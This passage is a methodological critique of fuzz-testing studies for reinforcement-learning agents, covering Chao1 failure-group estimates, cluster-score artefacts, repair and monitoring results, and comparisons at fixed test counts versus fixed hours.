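estimated groups = observed groups + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the number of groups that appear exactly once in the sample and *f*₂ the number that appear exactly twice. If many groups appear only once, there are probably others that the sample just missed.

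Suppose a tester runs random scenarios until 40 have failed, and the failures fall into five groups with 20, 16, 2, 1 and 1 members. Then *f*₁ = 2 and *f*₂ = 1, and the estimate is 5 + 4/2 = 7. This estimate is rough, since one more failure in either single-member group would lower it to 5.25. A version that corrects for small-sample bias adds *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)) to the five observed groups instead and gives 5.5 for the original 40 failures.

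For the same sample, the chance that the next random failure belongs to a new group is roughly *f*₁ divided by the sample size, or 2/40 = 5%.

Chao1 assumes that the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because each failure affects where it samples next. The plain optimiser that returned 1,000 failures from peak A has one group with 1,000 members, so *f*₁ is zero and the estimate is one group, although peaks B and C exist. A MAP-Elites archive has the opposite problem because it keeps one scenario per cell. If a tester treats 30 filled cells as 30 groups, every group appears exactly once. The basic formula then divides by zero because no group appears twice, and the corrected formula estimates 465 groups.

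Testers therefore need a separate random sample, which can require many runs. On the landing map, finding 40 failures takes about 485 random runs. For the cart policy that Lin and colleagues tested, which fails in 0.226% of random scenarios, it would take about 17,700.

Even then, the result is closer to a lower bound than to a total. Peak C accounts for only 2.4% of random failures on the landing map, so a sample of 40 failures has a 38% chance of missing it. The sample would then contain many failures from each of A and B, and Chao1 would estimate that no peaks are missing.

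### Six methods, three tasks and 12 hours

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published in July 2026, compares six methods on the car in the valley, the two-legged walker and the driving simulator CARLA. The methods are random testing, an updated version of MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, the diffusion model of Li and colleagues (here called G-Model), the quality-diversity search of Mazouni and colleagues (QDFuzz), and SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if its sequence of states resembles earlier ones. Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times.

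They counted a crash only if a second policy passed the same scenario. They treated two crashes as distinct if the starting state or the path differed, which excludes little more than exact repeats. The table gives averages, with clusters counted under the 20% rule.

| Method | Valley car, crashes | Walker, crashes | Walker, behaviour clusters | Walker, input clusters | CARLA, crashes | CARLA, behaviour clusters | CARLA, input clusters |
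|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 157 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 291 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 77 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 195 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task. On the walker, it found 49% more crashes than random testing but covered fewer behaviour clusters. QDFuzz covered the most clusters there, but its lead over random testing (16.4 against 15.8) is much smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions, which was about 2 for both methods. Its lead over MDPFuzz is more convincing.

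The CARLA results vary far more. The standard deviation of the number of crashes found was 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz, so five repetitions are too few to show which of the two finds more. QDFuzz covered fewer behaviour clusters than random testing, although its score varied widely.

Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's overall lead in crashes found is statistically significant. They presumably combined all three tasks to get this result, because with five repetitions their test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 on any single task.

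Random testing came second on the valley car and the walker, ahead of four tools built to find failures. QDFuzz's 7,330 crashes on the walker would look like a success if the table didn't include random testing. Random testing is also easy to run and estimates the failure rate, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Scores of exactly 2.0

Kang and colleagues report 36 cluster scores. Twenty of them, including the behaviour scores for all six methods on the valley car, are exactly 2.0, with no variation over five repetitions. None of the 36 is lower. The lower limit of the clustering rule would produce this pattern.

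They almost certainly clustered each method's failures separately. Clustering all methods' failures together could explain the valley car's results, if there were only two clusters and every method reached both. It could hardly explain the results for the walker's inputs, where SeqDivFuzz covered eight clusters on average with only 97 crashes. Random testing would then have had to place about 8,000 crashes in exactly two of the eight or more shared clusters, five times in a row.

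A score of 2.0 can therefore result from one kind of failure, two kinds, or several that the rule merged, so it is weak evidence that G-Model or SeqDivFuzz found less varied behaviour on the walker.

Separate clustering also makes the scores depend on sample size. On the walker, the three methods with at most 1,050 crashes all have behaviour scores of 2.0, and the three with more than 7,000 score between 13.0 and 16.4. In CARLA, the two methods with the fewest crashes have the highest input scores. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of crashes from each method, say 97, cluster all of them together, and count how many clusters each method reaches. Repeating this with new draws would show how stable the ranking is.

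Kang and colleagues examined two walker runs from each of two clusters and found some evidence that the clusters reflect different kinds of failure. In the runs from one cluster, the robot was unsteady at low speed and fell forwards, and in the runs from the other, it lost its posture and fell backwards. But four runs out of thousands are too few to validate a count of 16.

The text also wrongly cites SeqDivFuzz's 8 on the walker as the highest behaviour diversity. In the table, 8 is its input score, and its behaviour score is 2.0. Its behaviour score is above 2.0 only in CARLA, where G-Model scores higher. So the data don't support the paper's conclusion that SeqDivFuzz is especially good at finding diverse crash behaviour.

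Kang and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the starting points that led different methods to crashes, and concluded that the methods complement each other. They may be right, but two searches can start from different points and still reach the same failure.

### Retraining and monitoring

To test whether the crashes help repair the walker policy, Kang and colleagues retrained it on each method's crashes, mixed with normal runs. They then ran all six methods on each retrained policy for another 12 hours. The table shows the change in the number of crashes that three of the methods found. The last column gives the failure rate on 1,000 random scenarios, which was 1.6% before retraining.

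| Source of the retraining crashes | Same method | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Failure rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | 1.7% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | 1.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | 1.6% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | 1.9% |

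The paper highlights QDFuzz's 41.5% as the largest gain from repair. But after the policy was retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, random testing and MDPFuzz found more crashes than before. Retraining on crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz also reduced the number of crashes QDFuzz found by more than retraining on QDFuzz's own crashes did, in one case by 79.5%. The 41.5% gain therefore doesn't show that diverse crashes are better for repair.

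Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes led to fewer crashes under all six methods. The text gives these reductions as 17.5% to 79.5%, but the smallest in the table is 2.0%. The text also lists G-Model, but not QDFuzz, among the methods whose crashes may make the policy worse overall. In the table, the failure rate on random scenarios fell for G-Model and rose for QDFuzz. A change from 1.6% to 1.9% is only three scenarios in 1,000, so neither result is strong.

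Retraining seems to have changed which scenarios fail more than it changed how many fail. After the QDFuzz repair, 19 of the 1,000 random scenarios failed, and the reported regression rate of 1.5% implies that 15 of them had passed before. If so, the repair fixed 12 old failures and introduced 15 new ones.

The starting counts are another problem. Before retraining, QDFuzz found 2,418 crashes in 12 hours, compared with 7,330 in the main experiment, and the other methods' counts are also lower. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

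For monitoring, Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise an approaching crash from 25 steps of a run. Each data set had 3,000 samples, 30% of them crashes, so always predicting safety would be right 70% of the time. The classifiers were right 93% to 100% of the time, even on crashes from methods they hadn't trained on, and they wrongly flagged at most 5.2% of safe runs. Crashes from different methods therefore seem to look alike near the end. This is not very surprising, because the crash samples were the last 25 steps before the fall, when the robot may already be toppling. SeqDivFuzz found far fewer crashes than the 900 each data set needs. If its set contains copies, some may be in both the training and test data, which would make the accuracy look too high.

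### Evenly spread sampling

Randomly chosen scenarios cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. Lin and colleagues propose a method, PRT, that fills the gaps. For each new scenario, it finds the parameter with the widest gap between existing values and places the new value near the middle of that gap. It then keeps only the earlier scenarios close to this value and repeats the process for the remaining parameters. PRT doesn't use the results of earlier runs.

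PRT counts an empty stretch at the edge of a range double, so it tries the edges early. Lin and colleagues use this deliberately, because the most extreme starting values are the hardest on most of their tasks. For the valley car, whose hardest starting values are in the middle, they remap the values so that PRT starts there.

Over 20 repetitions, PRT needed an average of 63 runs to find the first failure of the cart policy, compared with 492 for random testing. The averages for PRT and random testing were 70 and 533 for the lander, 444 and 2,177 for the valley car, and 525 and 1,261 for the humanoid.

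Spacing tests evenly can't by itself explain reductions of 80% or more. If one failing region covers 1% of a line and could be anywhere, 100 evenly spaced tests are enough to hit it, and it takes about 50 on average. Random testing takes 100 on average, so even spacing can only halve the number of tests. Most of PRT's advantage on the cart, the lander and the valley car probably comes from using information about roughly where the failures are. Lin and colleagues didn't test a version without this information, which would have separated the two effects.

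They also measured how widely each method spread its first 10,000 scenarios, using an entropy estimate based on the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour. On the cart, the estimate was 0.45 for PRT, 0.21 for random testing and −4.35 for MAP-Elites. The estimate is roughly the logarithm of the volume covered, so MAP-Elites covered about 1% as much volume as random testing on the cart, and about 30% as much on the lander and the valley car.

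This is consistent with QDFuzz's high behaviour score on the walker, because similar starting scenarios can lead to different behaviour. QDFuzz's input score there was only 2.0. But a method that concentrates on a small part of the scenario space can miss whole regions of failure, as MAP-Elites did on the cart.

### Fixed test counts and fixed hours

QDFuzz found fewer crashes than random testing in the 12 hours on the walker, but it also ran far fewer tests. The table uses the totals that Kang and colleagues report. SeqDivFuzz stopped within eight hours, so the figure for its time per test is an upper limit.

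| Method | Tests in 12 hours | Seconds per test | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 0.10 | 8,026 | 18 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 0.12 | 11,945 | 33 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 0.33 | 7,330 | 56 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | at most 3.9 | 97 | 13 |

QDFuzz found the most crashes per test and would probably have come first if every method had run the same number of tests. Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 runs, which favours a search that is well guided but slow to calculate. Giving each method equal time favours those that choose the next scenario quickly, especially when the simulator is fast.

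If each simulation took ten seconds longer and nothing else changed, random testing would complete about 4,280 tests in 12 hours and find 77 crashes, while MDPFuzz would find 142 and QDFuzz 233. These figures are rough because crash rates change during a search, but a slower simulator can reverse the ranking. In CARLA, where a test takes around 20 seconds, all six methods completed between 1,909 and 2,380 tests, and it mattered much less whether they were compared over the same number of tests or the same amount of time.

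Lin and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the valley car. MDPFuzz found its first failure in fewer tests than PRT (96 versus 444) but took longer (4.7 seconds versus 2.2). On a real vehicle, where each test takes minutes, MDPFuzz would be the better choice only if its 2,000 preparatory runs added no time.

Some methods also stop before the time is up because they run out of scenarios to mutate. This happened to CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz within four hours on the valley car and within eight hours on the walker. In each of the five repetitions on the walker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes, the same as the number of scenarios it started with, so its total may reflect a limit in the tool rather than how often the policy fails.

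A paper can avoid most of these ambiguities by plotting distinct failures against both the number of tests and the hours spent, including preparation, and by showing random testing on the same axes. Readers can then look up the result for their own budget and simulator speed.
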